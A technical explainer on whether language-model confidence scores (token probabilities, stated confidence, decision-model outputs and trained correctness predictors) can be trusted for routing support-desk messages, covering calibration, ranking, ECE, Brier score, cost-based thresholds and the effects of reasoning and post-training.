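# Can the confidence scores of language models be relied on for routing decisions? A comparison with trained classifiers

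## What is a confidence score, and what does routing need from it?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the chance that an answer is right. Businesses that build on language models (systems like the one behind ChatGPT, which write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use these scores for routing. A program compares the score with a threshold, then acts on the answer, asks a person, or passes the case to a stronger model. Routing is called gating when the only choice is whether an action may go ahead. The idea is older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

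In this section's running example, a customer tells a support desk that a third payout this week has bounced with an error code, that two contractors need paying by Friday, and that the status page shows nothing wrong. The message has to go to billing, technical, account or sales, or to a person if the software can't determine which. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows two systems handling this message. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model, answered "Billing" with no probability. Jev, a newer kind of system, returned billing with a probability of 0.97. The error code could have pointed to the technical team, so it matters whether the 0.97 can be relied on.

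### Where the number comes from

The operator of the support desk could get a score in four ways.

- **Token probability.** To write "billing", a language model first computes a probability for every token that could come next. The operator can read off the one for "billing", if the provider exposes it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction.
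- **Stated confidence.** The operator asks the model to add how sure it is, and the model writes "95%". The literature calls this verbalised confidence. The number is itself generated text.
- **Decision model.** This is a language model adapted to return probabilities over options in the request, without writing anything. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the format: text goes in, and numbers for yes/no questions, choices or ratings come out. The company TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, and a month later Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, could list competitors from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.
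- **Trained classifier.** The operator takes some thousands of old messages, each with the team that ended up handling it, and fits a model that outputs a probability for each team.

Classifiers do two different jobs in this literature. A classifier can do the task itself, reading the message and picking the team without a language model. Alternatively, a language model picks the team and a classifier estimates whether that pick is right. This second kind of classifier is called a correctness predictor, and it is trained on the labels "right" and "wrong" rather than on team names such as "billing" and "sales". Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built two types of correctness predictor. One is a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that reads the language model's internal state at the last token of the answer. The other reads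 only the text of the context, question and answer, so it also works with a model behind a commercial interface.

Whatever the source of a confidence score, someone has to establish what it is a probability *of*. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) calls this the referent of the confidence, such as the correctness of a selected action. Jev also estimated whether the customer in the example wanted a refund, and it answered "no" at 0.93, which is the same as "yes" at 0.07. An operator could misread the 0.93 as the chance that the customer wanted a refund. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, argue that part of the bad reputation of stated confidence comes from this confusion between confidence in the chosen label and the probability of the positive class. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev's answers to multiple-choice questions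 also come with a separate "confidence" value, which summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, not the chance that the top option is right.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers with that score are right. About 80% of the messages sent to a team with a score of 0.8 should then belong there. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so the operator can't use it to identify which messages are in the other 20%.

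Ranking quality is the degree to which right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

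A score can be calibrated without ranking cases well, and vice versa. If a language model sends 81% of messages to the right team and the operator attaches 0.81 to every message, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because every message gets the same score. Saha imagines a decision model that checks conversation logs and gives every failed conversation a 0.40 chance of failure and every good one 0.10. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups, but the default threshold of 0.50 would catch no failures.

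Real confidence scores can also be well calibrated yet poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch had a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 answer 10,705 questions, nearly all from a reading-comprehension set called SQuAD, and it got 81% right. When the model stated its own confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.07, but AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance. The classifier on the model's internal state had a gap of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. Choosing by calibration alone would have meant picking the model's stated confidence, despite its much lower AUROC. This was one small model, and a larger one may well give more accurate confidence ratings of its own answers, so these results don't establish which source is best in general.

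Bad calibration is much easier to repair than bad ranking. With some labelled cases, an operator can fit a rising function that maps raw scores to better probabilities (recalibration), which reduced the classifier's gap from 0.22 to 0.006. But a strictly rising function never changes which of two answers has the higher score, so it cannot improve the ranking. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the more general point that if a score has lost a distinction that bears on correctness, neither a new threshold nor more rescaling will recover it. The remedy, if there is one, is a score built from richer inputs.

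### Measuring the gap

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Say 100 answers have a score of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.6 and 50 are right. The gap is 0.10 in both groups:

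ECE = (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10

The trouble with ECE is that it can change with the number of bins even when the scores stay the same. For example, if 52 of 100 answers scored at 0.62 are right, and 78 of 100 answers scored at 0.68 are right, each group is off by 0.10. With ten bins of equal width, both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the groups fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.10.

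Using very narrow bins doesn't fix this, because bins with few answers are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated score gives an answer 0.8 and that answer is alone in its bin, the gap is 0.2 when the answer is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, so the average gap is 0.32 even though the score has no calibration error. With 100 such answers in the bin, the average gap shrinks to around 0.03. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that each sample size has a number of bins that gives the least bias, and that this number grows with the sample. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), bins with equal numbers of answers tend to have lower bias than bins of equal width. It also notes that modern models' scores are concentrated in the top few bins, so those bins carry nearly all the weight. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no method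 can consistently estimate the squared version of ECE without assumptions about the data. An ECE of 0.05 in one study and 0.08 in another may differ only because of the binning.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its main attraction is that reporting the true probability minimises it. Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system reports p. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p², so the expected loss is

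q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so any other value of p does worse on average. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Log loss is another one. The penalty is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero again gives p = q. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The Brier penalty for an answer never exceeds 1, whereas the log loss for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, with no upper limit.

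Developers often train classifiers by minimising log loss, which is a reason to hope that the outputs will behave like probabilities, provided the loss isn't modified. Alves and Vermeersch had about three right answers for every wrong one in their training data, so they gave each right answer a third of the weight of a wrong one to balance the classes. With that weighting, the score that minimises the loss for an answer with a 0.75 chance of being right is 0.50. They give this as one of two reasons why their classifier was so underconfident.

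The table compares three ways of scoring the 200 answers from the ECE example.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (too high) | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.215 | 0.629 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 (the true rates) | 0 | 0.66 | 0.205 | 0.597 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 | 0.647 |

ECE ranks the constant score equal to the true rates. The Brier score and log loss both rank it last, below even the overconfident score, because they also measure how well a score separates the groups. This makes them better all-round measures, but it can also make a single Brier score hard to interpret. In the experiment with Gemma, the classifier and a constant score both had a Brier score of 0.16 because the classifier's good ranking and poor calibration happened to cancel out. After recalibration, the classifier's Brier score fell to 0.09, the lowest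 of all the methods compared.

### What a mistake costs

Thresholds should come from costs. Let R be the cost of having a person review a case and E the cost of an error that nobody catches. Acting on an answer with a probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × E on average, and review costs R. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × E < R, which rearranges to

p > 1 − R/E

This is Chow's rule in its simplest form. Franc and colleagues give the general version, in which the system abstains whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

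If a review costs $1 and sending a customer to the wrong team costs $20, the threshold is 0.95, so the payout message, with a score of 0.97, would go straight to billing. If an error costs only $5, the threshold drops to 0.80, and if an error costs less than a review, reviewing isn't worthwhile. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The default in the decision-model interfaces that Saha tested is 0.50, which is right when an error costs exactly twice as much as a review. I doubt many operators who keep the default have checked this.

 

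The formula holds only if the reviewer is always right. If reviewers misroute 3% of cases, review costs R + 0.03 × E, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

It also takes p at face value, so calibration matters. If answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, acting on one costs an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1, the same as review. If they are right only 80% of the time, acting costs 0.20 × $20 = $4, four times the price of a review. A low ECE doesn't rule this out. Suppose a system handles 1,000 messages, is perfectly calibrated on 900 of them, and gives the other 100 a score of 0.95 when only 80 are right. Its ECE is 0.015, which looks excellent, but acting on those 100 messages still costs an average of $4 each. Routing depends on the gap between score and accuracy at and above the threshold.

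The 200 answers from the table show how each property affects cost. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $4, the threshold is 0.75. With the true rates, the operator acts on the better group and reviews the other, which costs $80 in errors and $100 in reviews, or $180 in total. The constant score sends everything to review, for $200. The overconfident score also costs $180, because miscalibration adds cost only when it moves answers across the threshold, and 0.9 and 0.6 fall on the same sides of it as 0.8 and 0.5. If an error costs $8 instead, the threshold rises to 0.875. The true rates then send everything to review, for $200, while the overconfident score still has the operator act on the better group, for a total of $260.

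A decision maker with calibrated predictions does best by acting as if they were correct, but only in a restricted sense, according to *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024). With the constant score, for example, the best anyone can do is review everything for $200, whereas a score that separated the groups would have saved $20. A similar limit applies to a cascade, which passes uncertain cases to a more expensive model instead of a person. Kotte (2026) proves in *UCCI* that a threshold on a calibrated error probability is cost-optimal in a cascade, but only among policies that use only the score, and assuming the larger model is equally accurate whichever cases it receives.

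### Coverage and risk

Many operators can't put a dollar figure on an error, but they can usually say what error rate they would tolerate or how many cases their staff can review. For them, the useful quantities are coverage (the share of cases the system handles without escalating) and selective risk (the error rate among those cases). Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the score is good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes as a common way to assess classifiers that may abstain.

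In the experiment with Gemma, acting on every answer (100% coverage) gave an error rate of 19%. When Alves and Vermeersch used the classifier's score to decide which answers to accept, they could keep 85.5% of answers at an accuracy of at least 90%, 62.1% at 95%, and 38.2% at 97%. At the 95% setting, 43% of the answers left for human review were wrong, so reviewers spent their time on the answers most likely to contain mistakes. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, they could not reach 90% accuracy at any coverage.

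The threshold that gave 95% accuracy was 0.53. That number is badly off as a probability, but this didn't matter because the threshold was set using labelled answers, and the score only had to rank the answers correctly. Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Minimising cost, maximising coverage under a limit on risk, and minimising risk at a required coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, a cut-off on the expected loss of each case. Any score that preserves the order of those expected losses is enough to build it. Good ranking is therefore enough for an operator who has labelled cases, but comparing a raw score directly with the threshold 1 − R/E also requires calibration.

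A target of 95% accuracy is looser than a cost threshold of 0.95, because stronger cases can offset weaker ones in the average. If 100 messages each have a true 0.99 chance of being routed correctly and another 100 each have a 0.91 chance, the average is 0.95, so acting on all of them meets the accuracy target. But if an error costs $20 and a review costs $1, acting on a message in the weaker group costs $1.80 in expected errors, so reviewing it would be cheaper.

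Finally, a score needs enough distinct values to give the operator a choice of thresholds. Sun and colleagues tested stated confidence on 25 model-dataset pairs and found a median of six usable levels, with more than half of the cases typically sharing one level. The operator has to accept or escalate all cases at the same level together. A support desk that wants to automate 70% of its messages may therefore have to choose between 40% and 95%, even if the score ranks messages well.

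## What does a language model's token probability measure?

A language model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. They start out as numbers called logits, one for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws one token from this distribution or takes the most probable one. The model computes the whole distribution anyway, so reading a confidence score from it takes almost no extra computation.

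### From tokens to labels

Suppose the support desk asks for a one-word answer to the payout message: billing, technical, account or sales. At the first position of the reply, "billing" has a probability of 0.80, "Billing" 0.05, "technical" 0.10, and everything else 0.05. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that none of the last 0.05 belongs to account or sales. The operator first adds up the spellings of each label, which gives billing 0.85. The allowed labels then have 0.95 between them, and dividing by that total (renormalising) gives

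0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.89 for billing, and 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11 for technical.

An operator who read only the top token's probability would have recorded 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, the message would go to a person at 0.80 but straight to billing at 0.89.

Renormalising can also hide how little probability the model gave to the allowed labels. If billing had 0.09, technical 0.01 and everything else 0.90, billing would come out at 0.90, even though the model would most likely have written something that isn't a label. That may be harmless (perhaps the reply was going to start with "The"), or it may mean that no label fits. Logging the total probability on the allowed labels next to the score would reveal these cases. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) used this total to choose among four prompts for each model, as a proxy for whether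 the model understood the task.

Labels that span several tokens take more work to score. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) arranges them in a tree and renormalises the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each branch. With the labels card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred, the first choice is between "card" and "cash". If "card" gets 0.6, and "_in" then gets 0.2 among the three possible continuations, card_in_transit scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The final "_transit" counts as 1 because nothing else can follow "_in". This method requires an extra pass through the model at each branch. Listing the options as A, B, C and D avoids the extra passes, since each letter is a single token.

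### Longer answers

If the support desk wants a written reply instead of a label, the natural score is the sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all T tokens in the answer y to the prompt x:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Multiplying the token probabilities to score a whole answer tends to give longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. The usual fix is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it gives 0.9 in both cases.

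Length normalisation, which takes the nth root of the product of n token probabilities, treats every token as equally important. Suppose a ten-token reply explains why a payout failed. Nine tokens have a probability of 0.99, and the one that names the cause has a probability of 0.30. The product is 0.27, but the length-normalised score is 0.88, which mostly hides the low probability of the token that matters most.

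Another method, called P(True), turns the problem back into one with two labels. The operator sends the question and the proposed answer to the model, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of A. This works for answers of any length but takes a second request. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested it at Anthropic on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code.

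Kadavath and colleagues also found that models assessed their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. P(True) is still a token probability, so it has the weaknesses described below.

### Why a likely text need not be a correct answer

A token probability measures how likely the model considers a token given the text before it, not whether the answer is correct. A correct answer can be improbable, or a wrong one probable, for several reasons.

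The simplest reason a string's probability can differ from the model's confidence in an answer is that different wordings of the answer share its probability. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model gives the answer Paris a probability of 0.95, but no single string has more than 0.5. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence in an answer as the total probability of all strings with that meaning. There are too many such strings to list, so the paper estimates the total by sampling 50 replies and counting how many give each answer. Showing the model a fixed list of options largely removes the problem, which is why Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing.

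Labels also gain probability for reasons that have nothing to do with the case at hand. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three such biases in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, when the prompt contained worked examples:

- The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, in that order, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
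- It favoured words that are common in its training text. On a balanced set of 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Lettered options don't escape this, because models also tend to prefer certain positions in a list.

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A". GPT-3 assigned positive a probability of 0.618, where an unbiased model would assign 0.5. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review with raw scores of 0.70 for positive and 0.30 for negative then gets 0.70/0.618 = 1.13 and 0.30/0.382 = 0.79, which renormalise to 0.59 and 0.41. They aimed to improve accuracy, which they distinguish from calibration in the statistical sense. Dhar and colleagues tried a related correction on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and average ECE rose from 0.26 to 0.28. Averaging the scores over five orderings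 of the examples lowered it to 0.21, so the order of examples still matters in at least one small, recent model.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the instruction in the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and measured the length-normalised probability of each answer after different prompts. After the question alone, the average score was 0.149, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answers, it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. If an operator edits the prompt, the old threshold is therefore likely to be wrong, and the score is best measured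 in the same context that generated the answer.

### What written reasoning does to the score

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate, but it also makes the token probability less reliable as a confidence score, more than any other factor does. The answer normally appears in the reasoning before the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat that answer.

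*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from three models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on commonsense questions and content moderation. Between 95% and 99.9% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the paper replaced the reasoning with text from a different question that had led to a different label, the models switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This is good evidence that the model only copies the answer token from the conclusion of the reasoning. If the token's probability reflected a separate assessment of the question, reasoning about another question should at least have lowered it.

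A little algebra shows where the uncertainty went. The overall chance that a model gives answer a is

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(a | question, r)

where r runs over all the chains of reasoning it might write. Suppose 70% of the chains for the payout message would end in billing and 30% in technical, and that each chain makes its own conclusion almost certain. The operator sees one chain and a score of about 0.99, whichever team it names. The 0.70 is in the first factor, the choice of chain, and one token probability at the end can't reveal it.

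Running the model many times and counting the answers would recover the 0.70, but this would take many times the compute, and the result might still not be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models without post-training were underconfident on grade-school maths when they reasoned before answering. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was often given in only a weak plurality of runs.

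Other researchers have found the same saturation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming an answer in the reasoning biased the token probabilities, which complicated a preregistered plan to evaluate them. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that token-based confidence was above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and that calibration got worse as the reasoning went on. That study compared confidence at every step with the correctness of the final answer, which is a questionable target for early steps.

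*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a workaround used on two of its question sets. The experimenters cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer as a single token, and read that token's probability, which they then rescaled using a separate set of questions. The model has usually settled on an answer by that point, so I expect this to relieve the saturation only partly. For simple routing tasks, it may be better to switch reasoning off and accept some loss of accuracy to get a usable score.

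### Before and after post-training

A model fresh from pretraining might be calibrated because pretraining minimises log loss on the next token, which rewards reporting the true probability. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument to whole answers. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. They conjecture that training reaches this point, but only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. Their experiments fit this well, since models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters.

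Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose billing is right for 70% of messages of a certain kind and technical for the other 30%, and the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers "billing" with probability p, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1. The true rate of 0.7 earns less, so training pushes the probability towards certainty.

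In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly overconfident, but dividing its logits by 2.5 (a "temperature" of 2.5) largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

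OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted calibration before and after post-training and found a higher expected calibration error (ECE) afterwards. Müller and colleagues point out that it did not examine how the scores had shifted. The loss of calibration also varied between models. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 assigned an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

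Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that post-training still harms calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found Meta's Llama-3.1-8B well calibrated on a broad knowledge test before post-training and significantly overconfident after it. Müller and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five providers. Many of the post-trained ones put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every question, so their scores vary too little for a threshold to distinguish well between answers. Mistral's models were an exception.

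The kind of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage, using sampled answers rather than token readouts. The pretrained model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, and both kinds of training minimise log loss. A third version, trained further on which of two answers people preferred, was much worse calibrated. Yaldiz and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B on commonsense questions, where ECE was 0.17 at the start, 0.06 after training on labelled answers and 0.15 after reinforcement learning. That comparison is less controlled, because the model trained on labels also stopped writing out its reasoning. The small drop from 0.17 to 0.15 does not indicate better confidence scores. When nearly every score is close to 1, ECE is close to the error rate, which had fallen from 19% to 16%.

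The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. Müller and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral commit to an answer early and give it nearly all the probability, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options and are calibrated at least as well as the pretrained models. But Yaldiz and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models, almost every answer token had a probability above 0.99. The two teams used different questions, prompts and model sizes, any of which could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests these differences separately, a reasoning model's family is a poor guide to whether its token probabilities are usable.

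Dhar and colleagues more recently measured the calibration of post-trained models on classification tasks. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw label probabilities with randomly chosen examples in the prompt.

| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
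| Commonsense questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Deciding whether to call a tool | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The table has no results for pretrained versions, so it can't show how much of the error comes from post-training. It does show that the error depends on the task. Qwen3.5-9B's error looks acceptable on three rows but is at least twice as large on the fourth, which is the closest to gating an agent's actions. Its ECE was 0.11 on a set of 60 user intents, the task most like the support desk's.

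There is less public evidence on the calibration of the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator who wants to use such a model's token probabilities will have to measure their calibration on labelled cases.

### Getting the probabilities from an API

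Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. Dhar and colleagues changed two lines of code in vLLM, a common open-source serving program, so that it returned probabilities for only the allowed labels.

The provider of a commercial model decides whether users can see its token probabilities, which are usually given as logarithms ("logprobs"). Google has exposed them for at least some Gemini models. Dhar and colleagues obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses them from Gemini 3 Flash. This doesn't guarantee that they are available for newer Gemini models, let alone for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an operator should check that the exact model provides them at the intended reasoning setting before designing a router around them.

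An interface that gives access to token probabilities may return only some of them. Dhar and colleagues say they tested only one proprietary model partly because commercial interfaces return limited logprobs. If an interface lists only the most probable tokens, a label may be missing from the list. Its probability is then unknown, but it can't exceed that of the least probable token listed. A missing probability of at most 0.004 hardly matters, but one that could be as high as 0.04 might move a case across a threshold.

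If the provider returns no probabilities, the operator can send the same request repeatedly and count how often each label appears. Twenty requests give scores in steps of 0.05, and the estimate for a label with a true probability of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07. These estimates are too coarse for a threshold of 0.95, and they cost up to twenty times as much as reading the probability from a single reply.

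## When a model states its own confidence, where does the number come from?

Even if a provider hides token probabilities, an operator can ask the model how sure it is. This works through any text interface and adds only a few tokens to the reply.

### Ways of asking

Researchers have tried several kinds of prompt. Adapted to the support desk, they look like this:

- **A percentage with the answer.** "Which team should handle this message: billing, technical, account or sales? Give the team and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is the right one."
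- **A second question afterwards.** Once the model has picked billing: "How likely is it that billing is the right team? Reply with a number from 0 to 100."
- **A verbal grade.** "Name the team, then say how sure you are: almost certain, likely, better than even, or unlikely."
- **Several guesses with probabilities.** "Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is right."

The prompts vary in their scales and instructions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options, and requires a format that software can parse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that lists ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with the probability range next to each, and allows no explanation.

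In some studies, the model states its confidence before it answers. That number is a forecast of whether the model will succeed rather than a rating of a particular answer, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

### The early studies

The first models to state calibrated confidence had to be trained to do so. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow its arithmetic answers with a confidence such as "61%". The training label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, its answer to each one was labelled 30%, even for an easy one like 500 − 100.

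The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and tested it on other kinds. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant score. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). So the skill only partly carried over to new kinds of questions. The model also seemed to produce only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

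A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial chat models could state usable confidence without such training. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, about 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Few providers exposed token probabilities, so the baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table shows the ECE for GPT-4. The paper describes its ECE as averaging squared gaps, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with those from other studies.

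| Source of the score | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Verbal grade, converted using a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal grade, converted using measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

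Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets, perhaps because listing alternatives leaves less probability for the top guess. The last two rows use the same replies and differ only in the number assigned to "likely". One uses the value that 123 survey respondents gave the word, and the other uses GPT-4's accuracy when it said "likely". Using GPT-4's accuracy instead of the survey value cut the error on science questions from 0.148 to 0.028.

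But these gains were nearly all in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured ranking, using the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. On science questions, this area was 0.820 for the ten samples, 0.843 for one guess and 0.815 for four. Calibration got worse when GPT-3.5 gave its confidence in reply to a second question instead of alongside the answer, with ECE on science questions rising from 0.234 to 0.340.

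Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were more pessimistic. They tested five models on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated confidence scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63.

They also compared five ways of asking, including step-by-step reasoning and showing the model its answer in a fresh conversation and asking how likely it was to be correct. None was consistently best. A low ECE can also be misleading. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the scores couldn't separate wrong answers from right ones because they were all the same.

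### What newer models do

Stated confidence has improved since then, but unevenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Opus used the whole range of confidence, and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were close to 25% or above 80%.

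This test probably makes the stronger models look better than they are. A quarter of its questions are unanswerable by design, such as what colour a certain Madrid kiosk was on a certain day, so a model can do well by recognising which type of question it has been given. Support messages don't divide as clearly into answerable and unanswerable ones.

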